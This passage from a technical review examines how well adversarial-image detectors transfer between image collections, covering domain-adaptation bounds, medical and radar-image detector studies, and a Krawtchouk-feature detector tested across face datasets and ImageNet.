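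Here, $h$ is a detector and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all detectors that the chosen design could produce, such as one network with every possible setting of its weights. $S$ and $T$ are the source and target streams of images, each containing clean and adversarial images. The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source images that the detector mislabels, and the target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of target images that it mislabels.

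The HΔH-divergence measures how differently two detectors can behave on the two streams:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big| .$$

The divergence between the source and target images is large if some pair of detectors agrees on nearly all source images but disagrees on many target images. Good results on the source images then don't show which detector would be right on the target images.

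The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single detector in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. It would be large if, for example, high-frequency detail indicated an attack in the source images but came from ordinary blood vessels in the target images, and no detector in $\mathcal{H}$ could handle both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that making the two sets of images look alike may not help if $\lambda$ is large.

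To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the detector that achieves $\lambda$. If $h$ mislabels a target image, then either $h^*$ mislabels it too or the two detectors disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By definition, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

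The bound is useful for thinking about transfer but poor at predicting a score. A network flexible enough to tell CIFAR pictures from retinal photographs can make the divergence equal to 2, its maximum. The bound includes half the divergence, which is then 1, so it guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) shows that this can happen even with linear classifiers. A flexible network can also have a small $\lambda$ because it can learn a separate rule for each collection, but to do that it must be able to tell the collections apart, which makes the divergence large.

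An engineer also cannot measure $\lambda$ without labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of that data would not need to adapt a source model. In their tests on product reviews, they cautioned that the plotted bounds were not estimates of the true error. The distance term alone was well above one half for two of the source domains.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 bounds of this general type and found that none of the original papers had calculated the full value of its own bound. They calculated four bounds on a digit task and an X-ray task. All four were vacuous, meaning that they allowed an error of 100%, until part of the training data was used to tighten them. The tasks were also favourable, because any image that could appear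 in the target could also appear in the source, which is not true of a move from CIFAR-10 to retinal photographs.

Rosenfeld and Garg give a tighter bound on target error. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the original on source images and disagree with it on unlabelled target images. If the critic can't disagree much, the original model probably works on the target. Across eleven vision datasets, including satellite and medical images, one version of the bound held for about 99% of the shifts when the training method had not deliberately hidden the differences between source and target. It differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) notes that the bound's accuracy depends critically on how well the disagreement is estimated. Applying the bound to a detector would require a target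 sample that included adversarial images.

### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

A toy example shows two ways a transferred detector can fail. Suppose its scores are normally distributed. On the source dataset, clean images have a mean score of 0 and adversarial images a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of clean images and 91% of adversarial ones.

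On one target collection, both means rise by 2 and nothing else changes. On another, both means rise by 2 and both standard deviations grow to 3.

| | Source | Target with shifted scores | Target with shifted and wider scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scores: mean, standard deviation | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Adversarial scores: mean, standard deviation | 3, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| False-positive rate at the old threshold | 5% | 64% | 55% |
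| Recall at the old threshold | 91% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Recall with a new threshold at 5% false positives | 91% | 91% | 26% |

With equal spreads, the AUC depends only on the gap between the means, $g$, divided by the standard deviation, $\sigma$:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{recall at 5\% false positives} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

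where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A shift leaves $g/\sigma$ at 3, so moving the threshold to 3.645 repairs the detector completely. The wider scores reduce $g/\sigma$ to 1, and then no threshold gives both few false alarms and high recall.

At the old threshold, the error on a balanced test set is 32% when the target's scores are only shifted and 34% when they are also more spread out. An experimenter who reported only accuracy could not distinguish the first case, which is repairable, from the second.

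Ben-David's bound doesn't separate them clearly either. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every threshold on this one score and the sample is unlimited, the three terms for the shifted target are 6.9%, 35.5% and 31.5%, which add up to about 74%. The true error is 32%, and guessing would give 50%. The bound for the target with wider scores is about 88%.

In the additive model, scores shift when $w\cdot T(x)$ has a different average in the new collection, perhaps because every image is sharper, and they widen when the content varies more from image to image. The AUC can also be 0.76 without any extra variation if the gap shrinks from 3 to 1 while the spread stays at 1, because $g/\sigma$ is again 1. This would happen if the new perturbations were only a third as strong in the frequencies the detector uses, which is a realistic worry given the differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

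### Predictions to test

Varied training data should help a detector transfer. Training on a varied collection discourages the detector from relying on features that differ greatly between clean images. A detector trained only on faces may still rely on a feature that varies little across faces but widely across street scenes. Transfer from a varied collection to a narrow one should therefore be easier than the reverse, and Wang's group found this pattern.

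Ben-David's group formalises this for several sources. The relevant divergence is then between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources, which can resemble the target more closely than any single source does. But one detector must work well on both the whole mixture and the target.

Results from steganalysis suggest that varied training images have limited benefit. Borghys, Bas and Bruyninckx (2018), in *Facing the Cover-Source Mismatch on JPHide using Training-Set Design*, first identified how an image had been processed and then used a detector trained for that processing, which worked better than training on a mixture of sources. Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues (2020), in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis*, also compare diversity and specialisation as competing remedies at different training-set sizes. Variety should be most useful when the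 engineer doesn't know what the target images will be like or can't get enough of them.

Source data should also become less useful as labelled target data accumulates. Ben-David's group gave an example based on its review data and a simple linear classifier. By their bound, it is better to ignore the source completely once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. That number rises with model complexity and falls as the domains become less alike, so it can't be applied directly to a detector network.

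Recalibration should be enough only if the scores have only shifted, so that the AUC on the target is close to that of a target-trained detector. If the AUC is much lower, the detector needs new weights, which can help only if some of its features still separate the target's clean and adversarial images. An engineer can find a shift or a wider spread in the scores using clean target images, but has to attack the new classifier and run the detector on the results to find out whether the trace is weaker.

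## Detectors trained within medical and other specialised collections

Detectors that are trained on medical images and read the classifier's activations often reach an AUC of 99% or more against standard attacks on such images. A detector transferred from another dataset would fall well short of that with an AUC of 85%. However, the scores depend on the detector, the protected network and the attack, and some detectors trained on medical images score far below 99%.

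### Detectors on three medical collections

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, ran what they believed to be the first tests of detectors on medical images. They used retinal photographs (fundoscopy) labelled for diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung, and close-up photographs of skin (dermoscopy) labelled for melanoma. Each collection had two classes, and the protected classifier for each was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained further on the medical images at 224 by 224 pixels.

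| Collection | Images for training the classifier | Images for training the detector | Images for testing the detector | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundoscopy | 75,397 | 8,515 | 2,129 | 91.0% | 81.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 53,219 | 6,706 | 1,677 | 94.0% | 61.3% |
| Dermoscopy | 18,438 | 426 | 107 | 87.6% | 78.7% |

They attacked the classifiers with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), PGD and a maximum-norm version of C&W, all with full access to the network. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, the three iterative attacks reduced accuracy to below 0.5% on every collection. FGSM reduced it to 1 to 2% on the first two collections and to 30% on dermoscopy.

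Ma's group trained four detectors on each collection. The first uses kernel density (KD), the measure that Feinman's group proposed. If the classifier assigns image $x$ to class $k$, and $X_k$ is the set of training images in that class, then

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of the image's activations in the next-to-last layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance.

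Another detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the distances to the $n$ nearest neighbours, in order, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an image's nearest neighbours give a LID of 1.7, whereas distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because all the neighbours lie far away at about the same distance. Adversarial images tend to have higher LIDs. The detector calculates one LID for each layer of the network, and a logistic regression uses these values to classify the image as adversarial or not.

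The deep-feature detector is simpler. It passes the 128 activations of the next-to-last layer to a random forest, which classifies by combining the votes of many decision trees. The last detector first rounds the activations to coarse steps, then uses a different conventional classifier. The AUCs, in percent, were as follows.

| Collection | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
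| Fundoscopy | KD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | LID | 94.2 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| | Deep features | 99.97 | 100 | 100 | 99.99 |
| | Rounded features | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.95 |
| Chest X-ray | KD | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | LID | 78.4 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| | Deep features | 99.97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Rounded features | 87.6 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 99.2 |
| Dermoscopy | KD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
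| | LID | 64.8 | 95.4 | 92.7 | 95.9 |
| | Deep features | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| | Rounded features | 86.5 | 89.3 | 95.5 | 93.9 |

KD and the deep-feature detector were close to perfect everywhere. Ma's group contrasted this with natural images, on which earlier papers often reported AUCs below 80% against attacks such as FGSM and BIM. The group cited those scores without rerunning the experiments, so the networks, image sizes and perturbation limits may differ. LID's AUC also fell below 80% against FGSM on two of the medical collections, so the contrast doesn't hold for every detector.

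Some of the medical scores are weak evidence because they come from few images. The dermoscopy test set has 107 images, and the group tested detectors only on the roughly 94 that the classifier got right. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 94 clean images, its actual false-positive rate could be about 3%.

The chest X-ray classifier has an accuracy of 94% but an AUC of only 61%, which suggests that it puts most images into one common class. If so, nearly all the correctly classified clean images have that label, and a successful attack moves them to the other class. A detector could then score well just by learning which class the classifier chose.

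*A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) checks this on a different set of chest X-rays, labelled for pneumonia, and a smaller set of retinal photographs. Its ResNet-50 classifiers had AUCs of 97.0% and 99.5%. With perturbations limited to 1/256, KD, LID, a Mahalanobis detector and two classifiers trained on activations all detected BIM, PGD and C&W attacks with AUCs between 98.8% and 100%. The test sets were small, with at most about 220 retinal photographs and 350 X-rays, but a lopsided classifier can't explain these scores.

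Ma and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one attack recognises others. Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD alone had an AUC of 100% against each of the other three attacks, on all three collections. These scores may overstate how well the detectors generalise, because the group trained and tested them on the same underlying images. Every clean test image had already appeared in training with the label "clean". These were the rounded-feature detectors according to the paper's text, but the deep-feature ones according to a caption. If the text is right, the rounded-feature detector did better on attacks absent from its training than on PGD images from a separate test set, where it scored 92.1% on chest X-rays. The reuse of images probably explains this difference.

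### Why the attacks were easy to detect

Ma's group argues that the network represents medical images more simply than natural ones. An intermediate layer responds strongly to large parts of a natural photograph, so a small distortion is hard to pick out from the other activity. The same layer responds to only a small part of a typical medical image, so a distortion elsewhere stands out. They also mapped which parts of an image most affected the classifier's answer. The attack moved the important region from the ear to the face in a picture of a cat, but from the lesion to places unrelated to the diagnosis in medical images. Their evidence consists of example pictures and plots, which make the explanation plausible but don't measure how much it explains.

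Yao and colleagues used BIM to raise the average activation of a late ResNet-50 layer as far as a perturbation limit of 1/256 allowed. On retinal photographs the average rose from 0.375 to 2.048, while on CIFAR-10 it rose only from 0.190 to 0.264. The medical activations were much easier to move, and therefore to push outside their normal range.

They also explain why repeated attack steps add up. Suppose a classifier has two classes, 0 and 1, and the attacker wants class 1. Let $z_i$ be an activation in the next-to-last layer, $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ its weights for the two classes, and $p_1$ the current probability of class 1. The gradient of the attacker's loss is

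$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0}-w_{i1}).$$

Only the factor $1-p_1$ changes during the attack, and it is the same for every activation. Each step therefore pushes the activations in the same direction, until they reach values that clean images rarely produce.

This derivation applies to any two-class classifier, medical or not. With more classes, the direction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which can change from step to step. Yao's group compared a two-class retinal classifier with a classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so part of the difference may come from the number of classes. Ma's group had trained three-class and four-class chest X-ray classifiers for its attack experiments, but ran its detectors only on the two-class classifiers. Running them on the others would have helped to separate the effect of the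 number of classes from that of the medical images.

Detection also depends on which network is being protected. In another of Yao's tests on retinal photographs, the attacker knew the network's design but not its weights, and used BIM with a limit of 4/256. KD had an AUC of 98.7% when the network was a ResNet-50 but 72.3% when it was VGG-16, an older design. LID fell from 99.5% to 81.5%, and a neural network trained on the activations fell from 100% to 95.2%. Tests on ResNet-50 alone are therefore not enough to conclude that medical adversarial examples are easy to detect in general. Yao and colleagues also found that attackers who take these detectors into account can evade them.

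### How ImageNet pre-training changes the attacks

An attacker without access to a hospital classifier's gradients can compute adversarial perturbations on a substitute (surrogate) network. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that these attacks work much better on some medical images when both networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

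The tests covered retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and used two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The perturbation limit was 1% of the full intensity range, or about 2.6/255, and the results are averages over the FGSM and PGD attacks. The table shows the classifier's AUC, so lower values mean a more successful attack.

| Classifier and surrogate | Ophthalmology | Radiology | Pathology |
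|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained classifier | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, randomly initialised classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, both randomly initialised | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different designs, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, both randomly initialised | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

In ophthalmology, attacks between pre-trained networks of the same design reversed the classifier's ranking almost completely. Ophthalmology was also where pre-training most improved AUC on clean images. In pathology, pre-training did not improve AUC, and attacks between pre-trained networks succeeded less than attacks between randomly initialised ones. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks which benefit from pre-training keep more of what they learned from ImageNet, so their class boundaries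 lie closer together.

This matters most to owners of small collections, who often need pre-training to get a usable classifier. The group trained ophthalmology classifiers on about 3,900 images, then attacked them with adversarial examples made on surrogates of the same design, which were trained on a different set of images ten times as large. The pre-trained classifier's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The randomly initialised classifier's AUC barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but it was already a poor classifier before the attack.

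A detector for a pre-trained medical classifier should therefore be trained and tested on sets that include attacks made on other networks. Ma's detection tests contained only attacks made on the protected classifier. Bortsova's group also questions Ma's claim that medical systems are easier to attack than systems for natural images. When attackers had no access to the classifier, the perturbations became visible before the attacks were highly effective. Ma's comparison was also uneven, because the attacks on medical images could produce any wrong answer, whereas those on natural images had to produce a particular one.

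### A 2026 detector based on noise

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that uses only the classifier's output. It adds weak random noise to the image, measures how far the predicted probability of disease moves, and takes the median of eight such measurements. The noise should hardly affect a clean image but disrupt a tuned perturbation, so that the prediction moves back towards the original class. The usual threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on clean images.

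The tests used chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, with three classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet. Mean detection recall across the FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool attacks was 94.8%, at a false-positive rate of 3.0%. Averaged over the classifiers, recall was about 96% on chest X-rays, 97% on brain scans and 92% on retinal photographs. The lowest single result was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs.

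These figures leave out failed attacks. For one chest X-ray classifier, the researchers also reported results on all 624 test images with failed attacks included. Recall was 86.1%, compared with a mean of 99.1% when failed attacks were excluded. The false-positive rate was still 3.0%, which would produce about 300 false alarms per 10,000 clean images.

The attacks stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer, which probably helped the detector. Noise can easily push an image back when it is just across the class boundary, but might not if the attacker had moved the image further. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that their method resists attackers who know about it, but they did not test it against such an attack.

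The detector has no trained weights, which makes it attractive for transfer, but its noise level still needs adjusting. For the attacks other than DeepFool, the best level for one network design was 0.05 on chest X-rays and brain scans and 0.03 on retinal photographs. For the other two designs, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.05.

None of these medical tests included a detector that examines only the image, so it is unclear whether the near-perfect scores of KD and deep features are a suitable standard for one. A fair measure of the transfer gap would compare a transferred image-only detector with one of the same design trained on the medical collection.

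Newer attacks and classifiers could also change the target-trained scores. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and distorts images less visibly than FGSM or PGD. The attack reduced one classifier's AUC from 0.79 to 0.39. The medical detector tests above include no attack of this type. The detectors in those tests also protect ordinary classifiers, whereas a hospital might use one that is adversarially trained, meaning trained to resist attacks. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced ordinary classifiers to 0% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, while adversarially trained classifiers kept 57 to 74%.

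### Radar images

Few studies test detectors on satellite-type images. The best documented use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms pictures of the ground from reflected radio waves. *DoFA* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher AUC than an existing detector against five attacks on radar pictures of ships. *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification* (Wang, Zhang and Chen) screens images by their frequencies, then runs the rest through an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one, and reports a detection rate of at least 95.73%.

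Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, studied a harder case using MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of army vehicle, with 2,747 training and 2,425 test images. The attack adds the radar reflections of one to three small objects, as if they were attached to the vehicle. With three objects, the accuracy of the three classifiers fell from at least 97% to between 8% and 17%.

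Their classifiers are Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight in place of a fixed value. The system classifies an image several times with different sampled weights and calculates

$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x,w)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y \mid x,w))\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The result is large when each sampled network is confident but the networks disagree, and the detector treats a large value as a sign of attack. Recall was 66 to 86% at a false-positive rate of 10%, and 81 to 92% at 20%. That is much weaker than the medical results, but the attack is also very different from PGD. Uncertainty had served poorly on medical images as well: in Yao's tests, a detector based on it had AUCs of only 49 to 62% against BIM and PGD.

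The area of the image that an attacker changes has a large effect even when the collection stays the same. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022), also on MSTAR, compared perturbations across the whole image with perturbations confined to a box around the vehicle, to the vehicle and its shadow, or to the vehicle alone. The AUCs of the LID and Mahalanobis detectors fell as the area shrank, by nearly 20% in the worst case. The study proposes a score based on the classifier's raw class scores $f_i(x)$,

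$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)},$$

which is low when at least one class score is high. Clean images had lower values than attacked ones even when the attack changed only the vehicle, and further training of the classifier widened the difference.

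## Detectors applied unchanged to a new image collection

The main evidence on transferring a detector without adaptation comes from Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Accurate and Secure Detector against Adversarial Perturbations*, later retitled *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained detectors on three face collections and, in a 2024 revision, on ImageNet, then ran each detector on the other collections without changing its weights or threshold. Detectors trained on ImageNet worked almost perfectly on faces, but those trained on faces did much worse on ImageNet.

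### How the detector works

The detector's only input is the image. It measures how strongly the image matches a set of fixed patterns, adds up the measurements for patterns of similar frequency, and passes the totals to a small conventional classifier.

The patterns come from Krawtchouk polynomials, a family of functions defined on a row of pixels. For an image $x$ of width $W$ and height $H$, with pixel coordinates $u$ and $v$, each measurement is

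$$c_{nm} = \sum_{u,v} x(u,v)\,\bar K_n(u; P_u, W)\,\bar K_m(v; P_v, H).$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ set the frequency of the pattern in the two directions, and $P_u$ and $P_v$, which lie between 0 and 1, set its position. The simplest function in the family is

$$\bar K_0(z; P, L) = \sqrt{\binom{L}{z} P^z (1-P)^{L-z}},$$

which is the square root of a binomial probability. With $L = 100$ and $P = 0.25$, it is a smooth bump centred on pixel 25. The next function, $\bar K_1$, is proportional to the same bump multiplied by $1 - z/(PL)$, so it is positive to the left of pixel 25 and negative to the right. It therefore measures whether the image gets darker or lighter around that point. Each further function crosses zero once more and responds to finer detail.

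Wang and colleagues chose Krawtchouk patterns as a compromise between sine waves and wavelets, to capture both the frequency and the position of a perturbation. Sine waves extend across the whole image, so they measure frequency precisely but give little information about position. Wavelets are short ripples confined to small patches, so they show position well but measure frequency less precisely.

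The next step groups the measurements into $B$ frequency bands of equal width. A measurement belongs to band $i$ if

$$\frac{i-1}{B}\sqrt{W^2+H^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{n^2+m^2} \;<\; \frac{i}{B}\sqrt{W^2+H^2}.$$

For a 100-by-100 image and ten bands, each band is 14.1 wide. The measurement with $n=30$ and $m=40$ has a combined frequency of 50, so it goes into band 4. The detector adds up the measurements in each band, separately for each position setting, and uses the sums as its features.

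A support vector machine (SVM) then labels the image. An SVM finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups of training points. Wang and colleagues describe it as the only part of the detector that learns, but they also offer two optional steps that use the training images: giving more weight to the bands in which clean and attacked images differ most, and dropping features that correlate weakly with the labels. Using these steps makes the detector depend more on the source dataset.

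A secret key determines which frequencies and positions the detector measures. This is meant to stop an attacker who knows the design from working out which features to avoid disturbing. Wang and colleagues don't claim perfect security, since an attacker who could query the detector many times might still reverse-engineer it. A detector applied unchanged to a new image collection keeps the same key and SVM weights.

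### Results on faces and ImageNet

The face collections are quite different. MEDS consists of police booking photographs, Multi-PIE of laboratory photographs, and PubFig of web pictures of public figures. All attacks in the cross-dataset tests were universal perturbations. The table gives accuracy in percent on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The results for transfer between face collections come from the 2023 version, and those involving ImageNet come from the revision.

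| Trained on | Tested on MEDS | Tested on Multi-PIE | Tested on PubFig | Tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.23 | 99.84 | 99.74 | – |
| MEDS | – | 100.00 | 99.88 | 79.90 |
| Multi-PIE | 95.37 | – | 99.63 | 58.82 |
| PubFig | 99.86 | 100.00 | – | 77.19 |

Detectors trained and tested on the same face collection were about 100% accurate on both MEDS and Multi-PIE. Detectors trained on ImageNet were therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points less accurate on MEDS and 0.2 points less accurate on Multi-PIE. This is close to the best possible result for someone who wants to protect a face classifier with a detector trained on general photographs.

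Some of these differences come from very few images. The MEDS scores are all consistent with a test set of 712 clean and 712 attacked photographs. If the set was that size, the detector trained on ImageNet made 11 errors and the one trained on PubFig made 2.

The drop in accuracy in the opposite direction, from faces to ImageNet, is harder to calculate because ImageNet is more difficult even for a detector trained on it. Wang and colleagues use a chart to show how well a detector trained on ImageNet finds universal perturbations there, and describe the result as about 5 points better than the strongest older detector. They give exact figures for FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks on five ImageNet classifiers, which the same design, trained on ImageNet, detected with between 81.19% and 99.03% accuracy. All three detectors trained on faces scored below that range on ImageNet, and the one trained on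 Multi-PIE scored 22 points below the bottom of it. The attacks differ, so the comparison is loose, but ImageNet's difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The Multi-PIE detector scored less than 9 points above the 50% that a program would have scored by flagging every image.

### The errors were false alarms

The Multi-PIE detector had a recall of 99.88% on ImageNet and a precision of 54.84%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its false-positive rate was

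$$F = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P} = \frac{0.9988 \times 0.4516}{0.5484} \approx 0.82 .$$

The detector flagged about 82% of clean ImageNet photographs as adversarial. Its recall was 99.88%, and it labelled 17.75% of clean images correctly. The average of these two figures is 58.82%, which matches the reported accuracy. In the earlier example of 10,000 images a day, this detector would catch all or nearly all of the 10 attacks and raise about 8,200 false alarms.

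The same formula gives the false-positive rates for the transfers between face collections. All figures are percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | Precision | Calculated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS | Multi-PIE | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| MEDS | PubFig | 99.91 | 99.86 | 0.1 |
| Multi-PIE | MEDS | 100.00 | 91.52 | 9.3 |
| Multi-PIE | PubFig | 99.99 | 99.27 | 0.7 |
| PubFig | MEDS | 99.86 | 99.86 | 0.1 |
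| PubFig | Multi-PIE | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| Multi-PIE | ImageNet | 99.88 | 54.84 | 82 |

Recall hardly changed, even between very different collections. Any drop in accuracy came from the detector misclassifying unfamiliar clean images as attacked. The accuracies of the MEDS and PubFig detectors on ImageNet imply false-positive rates of at most 40% and 46%, respectively. The true rates are probably close to those limits if recall was as high as in the other transfers.

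Wang and colleagues also tested detectors on attacks they had not been trained on, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A detector trained on FGSM missed 23% of the images attacked with FAB but wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the clean ones. This fits the additive argument, in which new images can push clean scores over the threshold, while a new attack can leave the scores of attacked images below it.

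It is unclear whether a new threshold would have made the Multi-PIE detector usable, because Wang and colleagues report scores at only one threshold and give no AUC. An ROC curve with the usual bowed shape could pass through the reported recall and false-positive rate and have an AUC anywhere from 0.59 to more than 0.99.

Assuming that clean and attacked ImageNet images have normally distributed scores with equal spreads gives a rough estimate of what recalibration would achieve. A recall of 99.88% would put the threshold about 3.04 standard deviations below the mean of the attacked images, and a false-positive rate of 82% would put it 0.93 below the mean of the clean ones. The means would then be 2.11 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93. The best threshold would give an accuracy of about 85% instead of 59%. A threshold set to flag 5% of clean images would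 remove most of the false alarms, but recall would be about 68%, so the detector would miss about a third of the attacks. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal spreads, and the scores of ImageNet photographs may well be more widely spread than that assumption allows.

### Whether variety explains the difference

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer from Multi-PIE to MEDS mainly to Multi-PIE's lack of variety, which they think left the detector with too little to learn from. This is plausible because in laboratory photographs with similar backgrounds, a little fine detail may be enough to distinguish an attacked image from a clean one. The SVM can then put its boundary just beyond the clean faces, and may misclassify an ordinary photograph of grass or gravel as attacked.

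Much of the table fits this account. Training on Multi-PIE gave the worst results on both MEDS and ImageNet, while training on ImageNet, by far the most varied of the four collections, transferred well to every face collection. The two older detectors that Wang and colleagues cite also did worse when trained on Multi-PIE and tested on MEDS than the other way round, so the asymmetry isn't unique to Krawtchouk features.

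PubFig fits Wang and colleagues' explanation less well. Its photographs come from the web and differ in lighting, background and camera, so they should be more varied than the police photographs in MEDS. Yet the PubFig detector was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the MEDS detector, at 77.19% against 79.90%. Either variety matters less than Wang and colleagues suggest, or a different kind of variety matters, perhaps in the fine texture and compression of the files rather than in what they depict.

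The asymmetry may also arise because transfer depends on whether the training images cover the target collection. Many ImageNet photographs include people, so a detector trained on ImageNet has already learned from some images of faces, while a detector trained on faces has not learned from images of anything like a teapot or a mountain. Although ImageNet is varied, it contains little that resembles a retinal photograph or a chest X-ray, so if coverage is what counts, the good results on faces may not carry over to medical images. Another possible explanation is image size, which probably changed too, since Wang and colleagues describe the faces as small-scale images and the ImageNet photographs as large-scale ones.

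The study did not measure variety or change it on its own. Researchers could isolate its effect by training detectors on equally large samples from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same attack and image size, and testing them all on the same faces and scans. If variety decides the outcome, the false-positive rate should fall steadily as the number of classes rises, but if coverage does, the rate on retinal photographs might stay high however many classes there are.

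Another way to add variety is to alter the clean training images. Wang and colleagues added images with Gaussian noise, isolated black and white pixels, or file compression to the training set and labelled them clean, so that the detector would not confuse harmless noise with an attack. Accuracy fell by at most about 5 points on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and rose in the compression tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the calculated false-positive rate was 12% originally, 17% with either kind of noise and 9% with compression. Each detector was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so the results do not show whether a Multi-PIE detector trained in this way would raise fewer false alarms on ImageNet.

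### Whether the attack pattern also stayed the same

The training and test images may have contained the same universal perturbation, which would make transfer much easier. Because the band sums are linear, the perturbation would shift every image's features by the same amount, apart from small differences where a pixel reaches black or white. The detector could learn that shift without having to recognise a new perturbation.

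Wang and colleagues don't state whether the training and test collections shared a pattern, but earlier practice suggests that they could have. Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition*, computed universal perturbations and three other types on ImageNet and applied them to faces. Wang and colleagues took their comparison scores for older detectors mainly from later work by several of the same researchers, and followed that work's protocol in their same-dataset tests. If they also used its attacks, two face collections attacked through the same network would have had the same pattern.

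In another experiment, they did change the pattern. They trained the detector on universal perturbations made for the network VGG-16, then tested it on patterns made for GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, with faces from the same collection. On Multi-PIE, accuracy was 99.87% for both networks, and on PubFig it was at least 99.30%. On MEDS it was 98.46% for GoogLeNet and 93.82% for CaffeNet, where recall fell to 90.45%. The detector can therefore recognise a pattern it was not trained on, at least among universal perturbations. But the drop in recall on MEDS is larger than any in the cross-dataset tests, which gives some reason to suspect that the patterns in those tests were the same or very similar.

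Nobody changed both the image collection and the attacked network in the same test, although using a detector on a new collection would normally involve both changes. The cross-dataset tests also leave out per-image attacks such as PGD. When the detector was trained and tested on the same dataset, its lowest accuracy against PGD among the ImageNet classifiers was 81.19%, for VGG-16, where it also flagged 20% of clean images as adversarial. A detector with that many false alarms on its training collection would probably not be usable on another one without adjustment.

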